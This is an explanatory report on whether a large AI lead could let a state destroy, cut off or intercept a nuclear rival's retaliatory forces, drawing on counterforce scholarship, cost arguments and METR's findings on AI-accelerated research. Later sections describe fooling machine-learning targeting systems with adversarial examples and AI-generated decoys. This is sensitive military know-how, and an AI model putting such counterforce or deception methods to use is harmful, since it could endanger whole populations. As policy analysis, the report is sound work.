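# AI and the Survivability of Nuclear Second-Strike Forces as a Strategic Threshold

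## What a secure second strike is and why AI is measured against it

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works only if the attacker believes that its victim could still retaliate after being struck first. In recent years, some analysts have argued that artificial intelligence might take that ability away. A state with far better AI than its rival might locate the rival's submarines and missile trucks, destroy them all at once, and then block or shoot down whatever was left. Others think this very unlikely. The dispute is over whether AI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation, and how anyone, including that state's leaders, would know that it had.

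A first strike is a nuclear attack on a state that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons. A second strike is that state's retaliation after absorbing the attack. Its ability to retaliate depends on the survivability of its forces, meaning the ability of its weapons and the means of ordering their use to outlast the attack. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike, or a "splendid" one in older jargon, is a counterforce attack that destroys so much of an arsenal that the victim cannot retaliate effectively. Damage limitation is the lesser aim of reducing the harm that retaliation could do, without necessarily eliminating it.

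When two rivals both have survivable forces, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this condition has restrained great-power conflict since the late 1950s, but that planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which target the rival's nuclear forces, because a successful one could start and finish a war within hours. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

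How much retaliation is enough to deter an attack is a political judgement, and a small force can be enough. According to *The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay in the Texas National Security Review, Britain and France sized their arsenals to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's numbers. The threshold in dispute also depends on the attacker's judgement, because it is the point at which a state could confidently strike a nuclear rival first and keep retaliation within limits it would accept. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani gave the example of an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to believe it.

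### How nuclear forces survive

Silos are heavily protected underground launch tubes. Their locations are known, so their survival depends on being numerous and hard to destroy. Having many silos also protects the rest of the force. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping American silos, warns that without them an enemy could hit US bombers at their bases and submarines in port with relatively few weapons.

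But a single missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that one such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. States with silos therefore prepare to launch on warning, firing after their sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive, so that the warheads hit empty silos. This is not strictly a second strike, because the state has not yet been hit, but an attacker still has to take it into account.

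According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the United States could fire its roughly 400 Minuteman III missiles within minutes. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia could fire its missiles in silos and on submarines just as quickly. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The obvious danger is a false alarm, and both countries rely on two independent detection methods to confirm an attack before authorising a reply.

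Ballistic missile submarines survive by hiding. *The Standstill Conundrum* describes them as a kind of insurance policy because the submarines in the deep ocean remain whatever happens to the silos. But it is difficult to get a launch order to a submarine under water.

Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile. They hide on land by moving around, and Russia's can disappear into the taiga. A headquarters can contact them more easily than it can contact a submarine. The United States has none. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, attributes this to politics, saying Americans would not have accepted nuclear missiles on their highways.

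A commander can send bombers into the air or to other airfields and then call them back, which is impossible with a launched missile. But bombers are vulnerable on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda now count about 60, down from about 67. Their satellite images show that Russia dispersed significant numbers of the aircraft to three other bases during the year.

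AI helps an attacker more against concealment than against hardening, because finding a submarine or a mobile launcher means picking faint signals out of enormous quantities of data, a task that suits machine learning. *The Standstill Conundrum* predicted in 2021 that within 20 or 25 years, networks of sensors and AI analysis would expose the mobile missiles, and perhaps the submarines, of all five states compared below at roughly the same time.

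### Who relies on what

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Such estimates are becoming harder to make because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. The treaty was the last source of official data on what the two countries deploy.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Warheads deployed | Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | Ballistic missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
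|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324, silos and trucks | 13 | 60 bombers |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | 475, about 130 of them trucks | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |

The United States keeps most of its deployed warheads on submarines, about 970, compared with 400 on silo missiles and 300 at bomber bases, not counting 100 to 120 shorter-range bombs in Europe. Two of its 14 ballistic missile submarines are usually in long overhaul, and one or two more are in other maintenance. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. SIPRI's figures imply that each carries 80 to 100 in practice, with four or five on each of 20 missiles. Even that many on a single surviving submarine would be catastrophic for an attacker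 that had failed to destroy it.

Russia divides its deployed warheads more evenly, with about 892 on land-based missiles and 704 at sea. Most of its land-based launchers carry the Topol-M or the Yars, and both missiles come in silo and truck-mounted versions.

China's force is the hardest to classify. It has more intercontinental launchers than either of the larger powers but far fewer warheads, and it stores nearly all of those apart from the missiles. Much of its retaliation would therefore depend on storage sites surviving and crews having time to arm the missiles. That is changing. About 320 of its launchers are new silos, and the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* cites a Pentagon report that some 100 of them now hold missiles. An attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to aim at all of them. China also has some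 300 truck launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, about a third of them with a nuclear role. It seems to be moving towards launch on warning as well. The Pentagon says it has at least three early-warning satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

China has refitted its submarines with the JL-3 missile, which has a range of about 10,000 kilometres. The older JL-2 could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. In *Statement for the Record*, evidence to a US congressional commission, Erickson (2026) expects the next class of submarine to be China's "first truly survivable undersea second-strike platform", which implies that the six now in service do not meet that standard.

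The reason for China's rapid nuclear buildup is disputed. Many in Washington think China is racing to reach parity with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the force has always followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find no evidence that the buildup will result in parity. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has since dropped from its reports, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

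Of the five, Britain has the narrowest base for a second strike. It keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times, carrying about 40 warheads, while everything else is in port or in storage. Maintenance delays have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years. France has about 50 nuclear-capable fighters as well as submarines, but 240 of its 290 warheads are for the submarines. A breakthrough in submarine tracking, if one is possible, would hurt Britain and France far more than Russia.

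### Three ways to lose a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways an attacker could defeat retaliation. It could destroy the weapons, which means finding every submarine and mobile launcher as well as hitting the silos. It could block the order to fire by disabling the sensors, command posts and links that make up nuclear command, control and communications. Or it could intercept the surviving missiles in flight.

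An attacker could combine all three, so no single one has to be perfect. Let *N* be the warheads ready for use, *d* the share that the first strike destroys, *b* the share of the survivors that never get a usable order, and *m* the share of those launched that missile defences stop. The number that arrive is then

*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*).

Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles. To illustrate with invented percentages, if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, 80 would remain. If attacks on the command system prevented half of those from launching, 40 would launch, and if defences stopped 80 per cent of those, eight would land. Most Russian missile warheads yield 100 kilotons or more, over six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Sensors cannot determine whether the attacker's leaders would accept eight such explosions.

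The multiplication also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because it averages losses when weapons survive or are lost in groups. A Russian submarine on patrol carries about 64 warheads. The attacker either finds it or does not, and missing one submarine would invalidate the calculation. The three shares are also hard to know beforehand, since nobody can rehearse the attack on a real opponent.

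The second route, attacking the command system, could also provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent if the attack only partly worked. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists, among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, enemy action against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response.

### Superweapon or general-purpose technology

People who study AI strategy care about second-strike survivability because nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can do to a weaker one. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times larger and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. As long as nuclear weapons impose this limit, a lead in AI would bring wealth and military advantage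 without letting the leader dictate to other nuclear powers.

If AI could defeat nuclear retaliation, it would resemble a superweapon, at least on the common assumption that a disarmed rival would have to give way. That would strengthen the case for denying rivals advanced chips and models, even at a high economic cost. If it could not, AI would be more like electricity or the steam engine, a general-purpose technology whose benefits come from wide use. A paper from OpenAI on international security leans towards this second picture, noting that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. On that view, a government gains more from spreading AI through its own economy and selling it abroad than from guarding it.

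A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It argues that the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact. If AGI does threaten deterrence, the commentary argues, everyone is in danger, including the winner, because states would take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

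The choice between denial and diffusion also depends on more than nuclear forces. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site Kritik Bakış, argues that it depends on how easily rivals can catch up, since a lead is more worth defending if they cannot close it soon. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If AGI mainly did the latter, governments would have reason to restrict the most capable models even if every submarine were safe, though they would have to keep those models from terrorists as much as from rival states.

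## The case that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

The argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy predates the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, an article in *International Security*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better accuracy has undercut hardening and better sensors are undercutting concealment, while arms reductions have left attackers fewer targets to hit. They think rich states can still keep their forces safe, at considerable cost, but that poorer states facing a technologically advanced enemy will struggle.

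### Accuracy, silos and fallout

Lieber and Press compare the best American missiles of 1985 with those of 2017. Allowing for both misses and malfunctions, a warhead on a land-based missile in 1985 had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and one launched from a submarine had a 9 per cent chance. By 2017 the chances had risen to 74 per cent for a land-based missile and 80 per cent for the most powerful submarine warhead.

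Even 80 per cent is too low for a disarming strike, so an attacker would send at least two warheads to each silo. If each has a probability *p* of destroying its target, and they succeed or fail independently, the number of silos expected to survive out of 200 is

200 × (1 − *p*)².

Lieber and Press report that 42 silos would be expected to survive an attack by the land-based missile of 1985. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, eight survive. They get to zero by assuming that missiles work 90 per cent of the time, rather than the traditional 80, and that crews can quickly reassign the targets of any missile that fails during launch. Missiles are now so accurate that the number of surviving silos depends mostly on how often the missiles work. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief also by Lieber and Press, gives a submarine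 warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target instead of 80, presumably because it assumes the higher reliability.

Greater accuracy has made misses rare, so attackers can also benefit from sending a third warhead at a silo. Previously, a warhead that missed would throw up a cloud of debris that could wreck the warheads coming in behind it, so there was little point in sending more than two. Postol (2017) explains that a new fuze also makes many more submarine warheads a threat to silos, without any improvement in the missiles' accuracy, by adjusting the point of detonation for warheads that would otherwise overshoot. Lieber and Press estimate that the fuze roughly triples the American submarine force's arsenal against hard targets.

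They stress that these results come from a model that leaves out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the victim's ability to launch on warning. The second omission is serious because the warheads might hit empty silos. Leitenberg (2026) lists the victim's launch policy among the factors that determine what a counterforce attack can achieve. He also points out that a capability that works against missiles in the open is lost when the victim puts them in silos.

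Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted the accuracy argument in a 2018 letter but thought it mattered little because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. China's roughly 320 new silos have since weakened that objection. Targeting each with two warheads would take about 640 warheads, or about two-thirds of the number the United States keeps on its submarines.

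Better accuracy could also reduce the number of people a strike would kill. To destroy a silo with a large warhead, an attacker has to detonate it near the ground, where the fireball sucks up debris that later settles as radioactive fallout. A very small weapon can destroy the silo from high enough to avoid most of this fallout, but only if it is almost perfectly accurate. For a weapon of 0.3 kilotons, Lieber and Press put the acceptable error at 10 to 15 metres.

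Lieber and Press modelled two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, using unclassified Defense Department software and invented locations. One attack used ten 455-kiloton warheads and the other used twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, which cut the total explosive power from 4,550 kilotons to six. Each attack had a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying any given site. The first would have killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula, while the second would have killed about as many as conventional operations, provided the sites were outside cities. The difference in deaths matters because a leader who did not fear retaliation might still refuse to kill millions of civilians. In an earlier article, Lieber and Press (2016) asked how deterrence would work once using nuclear weapons no longer automatically meant suicide and mass slaughter.

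However, five sites in a small country are a much easier case than hundreds in Russia or China. The small bombs in the model are also dropped by aircraft, which are slow and must get past air defences, whereas an attacker trying to strike before its rival can launch on warning needs missiles. Lieber and Press say that a 5-kiloton missile warhead could destroy a hardened target with an accuracy many countries can now reach. But by their figures, any weapon above 0.35 kilotons that destroys a typical silo will cause fallout. A fast attack on silos with little fallout would need much more accurate missiles than those in service.

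### Sensors and concealment

Submarines and mobile launchers rely on concealment rather than hardening, so the rest of the argument depends on finding them. Lieber and Press point out that sensors now come in more varieties, operate for longer stretches, detect fainter signals and transmit their data almost at once. They cite radar satellites that can detect moving trucks, and the American submarines that trailed Soviet ones during the Cold War.

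Proponents of this case expect seekers to keep gaining on hiders, for three reasons. Seekers are usually richer than hiders. A hider has to defeat every kind of sensor, including any it does not know about. Many countermeasures also create new weaknesses. For example, a launcher that stops transmitting is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders.

A force that relies on concealment can also go from very safe to completely vulnerable almost overnight once an enemy learns how to find it, and its owner might not know. AI makes this more worrying because a better way of analysing data that sensors already collect could expose a force without any new satellites for its owner to notice.

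Carr and MacDonald called this part of the case much weaker than the part about silos. They said it listed only trends that favoured the seekers, without considering how hiders would improve over the same period. Later work gives their criticism some support. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, noted that Lieber and Press had declared in 2006 that Russia could no longer count on a survivable deterrent, but a decade later wrote more cautiously of a trend. Snyder (2024) found the counterforce potential of ballistic missiles mostly unchanged, although accuracy was still eroding survivability. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduced articles suggesting that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining".

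If these assessments are right, the trends that Lieber and Press identified will not be enough to let an attacker disarm a major power. The attacker would also have to start improving much faster than its target.

### Pimpale's argument from cost

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could enable a country to disarm a nuclear rival. He lists six things the attacker must do, all in the same operation.

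| Requirement | What has stood in the way | What Pimpale thinks AI-assisted engineering could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the rival launching on warning | Leaders can fire before the warheads land | Faster-arriving weapons, and cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Destroy submarines at sea | The attacker cannot track them | Radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They disperse in a crisis | The same radar satellites |
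| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit, and quickly | Faster and more precise missiles |
| Intercept whatever survives | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout would kill tens of millions | Small, precise warheads |

His central claim is that all six are physically possible, and that deterrence has survived because doing them at the necessary scale is too expensive. This fits missile defence best, since Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan to put interceptors in orbit, was abandoned because of its cost. The claim fits some of the other requirements less well. Whether a satellite can detect a submarine in deep water is partly a question of physics, and a president's reluctance to use nuclear weapons first is not due to a lack of money.

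Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, an idea from Cold War debates about missile defence, to show how money could decide the matter. The ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of spending by the other. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A state that builds 1,000 more missiles spends $1 billion, and its rival must spend $10 billion to cancel them. If the interceptor instead costs $100,000, the rival needs only $100 million. The ratio has then gone from ten to one against the rival to ten to one in its favour, and a lagging state can no longer protect itself by adding missiles.

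The example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold saving for the mid-2030s, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, as much as the missile costs. In the longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects unit costs to fall further, by "orders of magnitude". The example also keeps the missile's price fixed. If the rival's own AI made its missiles ten times cheaper, even a $100,000 interceptor would only match the missile's cost.

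But a rich attacker might not need a favourable cost ratio. The United States has a much larger economy than Russia, so it could spend several dollars for each one Russia spent and still outbuild it. Pimpale thinks the attacker would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At $10 million each, they would cost $1 trillion. If each cost a tenth as much, the total would fall to $100 billion, which a superpower could spread over several years, although launching and replacing the interceptors would add to the cost.

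The longer treatment sets its scenario between 2032 and 2038, after AI has gone on improving at roughly its recent pace. AI agents do most programming and nearly all routine office work, but they are not necessarily superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. Russia, which lacks a significant AI industry, appears only as a possible target. Once its advantage is large enough, the leader needs another two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. It then attacks without warning in peacetime, when the rival's mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. The leader has to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival can respond.

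Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. Unless that lead grew, it would run out long before the build-up was finished. He thinks it could grow, because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between labs and because stronger AI can speed up its own development.

The surprise attack is harder to reconcile with the rest of the case, because a rival would have years to notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and could respond by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move. Pimpale recognises that an attacker that hid its preparations would avoid countermeasures only until a spy exposed them, while one that built openly might get the rival to give in without a war but would give it time to adapt. He expects the attacker to stay ahead because its better AI would let it improve its designs faster. The AI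 lead would then have to make weapons cheap and also keep the attacker ahead of an alerted rival for years.

### Where the money goes in aerospace

Most of what this attacker needs comes from the aerospace industry, so Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Most of that is engineers' pay and analysis, and the rest goes on test facilities, propellant and hardware. Another 21 to 22 per cent covers finance, legal work, compliance and sales, which is almost entirely cognitive labour. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production costs, including materials, bought-in components, technicians who weld and assemble, and engineers who oversee manufacturing and testing.

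If AI eliminated the first two categories of cost, including the test hardware, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. The hundredfold reduction in the interceptor example would require them to fall by about 97 per cent or more.

Pimpale also expects large savings in production, because bought-in parts include a good deal of engineering labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may be worth only a few thousand. Much of the difference is the cost of testing and development, which the manufacturer must recover from a small number of sales. Military products also carry the expense of compliance paperwork and of staff with security clearances, whereas a government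 would have to clear an AI system only once.

But the star tracker is expensive largely because so few are made, and mass production would make it cheaper with or without AI. Design is a fixed cost that adds a lot to the price of each rocket when a company builds a few dozen, but little to the price of each interceptor when it is spread over 100,000. Most of the cost is then materials, assembly and testing, where AI without robots helps least. Extrapolating from young launch companies with small production runs therefore probably overstates how much AI could save on a mass-produced interceptor.

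Pimpale also cites a 2021 index of AI exposure by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries, about level with real estate. The index does not estimate savings. Judging by the published figures, automating office and engineering work could plausibly bring a twofold or threefold reduction, but a tenfold reduction would also require big changes in factories.

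### The argument from superintelligence

Pimpale's attacker makes known technologies cheaper, while others expect AI to produce new ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and describe it as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". They think it could give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning the state could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. A greater advantage, which they call a "strategic monopoly", could let the state overturn the nuclear balance. They suggest it might do this, for example, by making submarines impossible to hide, by building a missile shield that stops retaliation, or through inventions nobody can yet foresee. They compare a country with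 sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they do not estimate what any of these systems would cost or how long they would take to build.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the intercontinental missile partly because the technology arrived slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow to attack before it was too late. By automating military research, a superintelligent AI might put its owner years, decades or even centuries ahead, leaving its rivals as vulnerable as the Soviet Union would have been.

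This argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will find some way to disarm a rival, and that the leader in AI could build what it requires in time. It does not depend on any particular sensor or weapon, so it is very hard to test. Proof that satellites cannot find submarines, for example, would not refute it.

The essay argues that no single method would probably be enough. Even if the attacker had located the targets, it would have to hit them all at once, and decoys are cheap. If it knew a submarine's position only roughly, it would have to use many warheads to cover a large area of sea. A missile shield would take years to build and would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship. The essay describes a combination as more plausible, in which a first strike destroys most of the force and defences stop the remaining missiles. A state might also avoid having to disarm its rival by using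 AI to win a series of concessions, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, though nobody can be sure which demand would start one.

The essay concludes that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use any uncertainty about a first strike to buy time and strengthen its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the author expects it to become economically and militarily obsolete unless another country supplies it with advanced models. The smaller nuclear powers are even more exposed. Pimpale's argument works only if the target's costs stay high while the attacker's fall, so it too is weakest against China, the rival that American strategists discussing AI usually have in mind.

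### What AI has accelerated so far

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

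According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

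Other assessments also point to rapid progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities of publicly available models that are useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away.

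Pimpale assumed that AI would keep improving at the pace of the past few years, so his dates for software may be too late. Faster research could also widen a lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and starts making two years' worth of progress at the old pace each calendar year, while its rival still makes one. After a year, the leader is 19 months ahead. If the rival speeds up equally at the same time, the gap stays at seven months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the rival needs only three and a half months to reach the leader's current position.

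None of this evidence concerns building satellites or missiles. Much of METR's testing used tasks with clear answers, which a computer can often check in seconds, whereas an engineer testing an interceptor has to build and launch one. Pimpale accepts that this limits his argument. He describes current models as poor at physical reasoning, though he expects labs to fix that with better training data. He also says that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

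He refers here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If design and software take up half of an interceptor programme's schedule, AI that did them instantly would only halve the schedule. For the programme to finish in a tenth of the time, AI would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work. A similar limit can apply to software research. Kwa, of METR, argues that a large increase in the code a company writes need not bring an equal increase in research, because researchers also do work that faster coding cannot replace, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

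Current military programmes give some idea of how slow the physical part is. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. AI could shorten these schedules most if it also automated the factories, and the same paper describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with factories that build more factories. METR's finding that the pace of AI research has doubled does not show how soon factories could be automated in this way.

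## The case that retaliation would survive advanced AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, think retaliation would probably survive because even an attacker with cheap satellites and missiles would have to use them against a rival trying to defeat them. The attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at the same moment. It could not safely rehearse, because the rival might mistake a realistic rehearsal for an attack and fire first. Meanwhile, the rival would keep making the attack harder, often with measures as cheap as hanging nets over roads.

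Those who expect retaliation to survive advanced AI accept that AI could help a state find submarines and mobile launchers, but they think even large improvements would not give that state the near-certainty a first strike requires. They are less confident that this would hold if AI research became fully automated and capabilities jumped suddenly, and they want governments to watch for that.

### Destroying everything at once

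Suppose a rival has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives. To destroy all of *n* targets with an overall probability *C*, the attacker needs a probability against each one of

*p* = *C*^(1/*n*).

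To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all five submarines, an attacker therefore needs about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. The required chance per target rises with the number of targets. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of China's roughly 130 intercontinental truck launchers would still have a 73 per cent chance of missing at least one. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.992 per cent chance against each.

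The attacker then has to repeat this success against every other part of the arsenal. If it has a 95 per cent chance of complete success against each of four kinds of force, its chance of complete success against all four is only 81 per cent.

In these figures, an attack that leaves a single survivor counts as a failure, but a leader might not judge it that way. In the five-submarine example, there is a 33 per cent chance that exactly one submarine survives and an 8 per cent chance that two or more do. A leader prepared to face retaliation from one submarine would therefore have a 92 per cent chance of an acceptable result, though even one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

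In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether destroying most of an enemy's nuclear weapons is useful. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long been to limit damage where possible, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The argument that an attacker must destroy every weapon at once is much weaker if a leader holds this second view.

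### When successes and failures come together

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the attacker would probably hunt all five submarines with the same methods. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 per cent chance of working, and reveals every submarine if it works and none if it does not. The attacker still destroys four and a half of the five submarines on average, but its chance of destroying them all rises from 59 to 90 per cent. This helps the case for a disarming strike, since a breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet. However, the chance that all five survive also rises, from one in 100,000 to 10 per cent.

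A slightly more general version separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker's method works at all against this rival on the day, and *r* the chance of destroying each target if it does. The chance of destroying all *n* targets is

*q* × *r*ⁿ.

More warheads and sharper sensors raise *r*, but they cannot raise the attacker's overall chance of success above *q*. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival has found a way to fool the whole system, the attacker cannot be more than 90 per cent sure of success.

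Deception can cause this kind of shared failure. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reviews research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning system misclassifies them. An example built to fool one neural network often fools others trained separately by different teams, and even quite different types of algorithm. The deceiver does not need access to the attacker's software, because it can train a substitute to do the same task and develop its deceptions against that.

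An attacker that ran three different programs over the same satellite images might get much less protection against being fooled than it expected, because separately built systems can share a blind spot. Sensors that rely on different physics are probably a better check, since a paint pattern that confuses a camera may have no effect on radar. Computer scientists have tried to make the algorithms more resistant, but in 2020 one team defeated 13 of the proposed defences. Most of this research involved image classifiers far weaker than today's best models, and it provides little evidence of how often a targeting system of the 2030s would have such a blind spot.

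False alarms raise the same problem. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for missile launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. A second look with the same error rate would cut the 100 false targets to about 0.01 per launcher if its mistakes were independent of the first look's, but it would remove none if the software misidentified the same vehicles again.

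### Why the attacker cannot rehearse

Armed forces usually find out whether a method works by using it and correcting the mistakes, but a state attempting a disarming strike would have no time to correct any. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile defence system faced Iraqi missiles that broke up as they fell, and the debris confused its tracking software, although nobody had designed this as a countermeasure. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system needed eleven software changes before it could deal with these missiles.

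Software's estimate of its accuracy is a poor substitute for trial and error. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Better systems may estimate their reliability more accurately, but they would still face conditions that nobody could include in their training.

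An attacker could test parts of the plan by firing missiles on a range and trying to follow real submarines for years. But a rival may keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises. A good tracking record would then show only that the method worked when those countermeasures were not in use.

Cyberattacks are even harder to test. Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to practise on a replica, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

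The defender can test much more than an attacker can. Lin (2025), in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, argues that a state knows its own forces better than any attacker does. It can simulate attacks on them to see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what it will face.

### AI as a tool for hiding

Geist's book makes the most developed case that AI would help the side that is hiding. Karadeniz's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar tricks. For example, Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce imitation radio traffic that is hard to tell from the real thing, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

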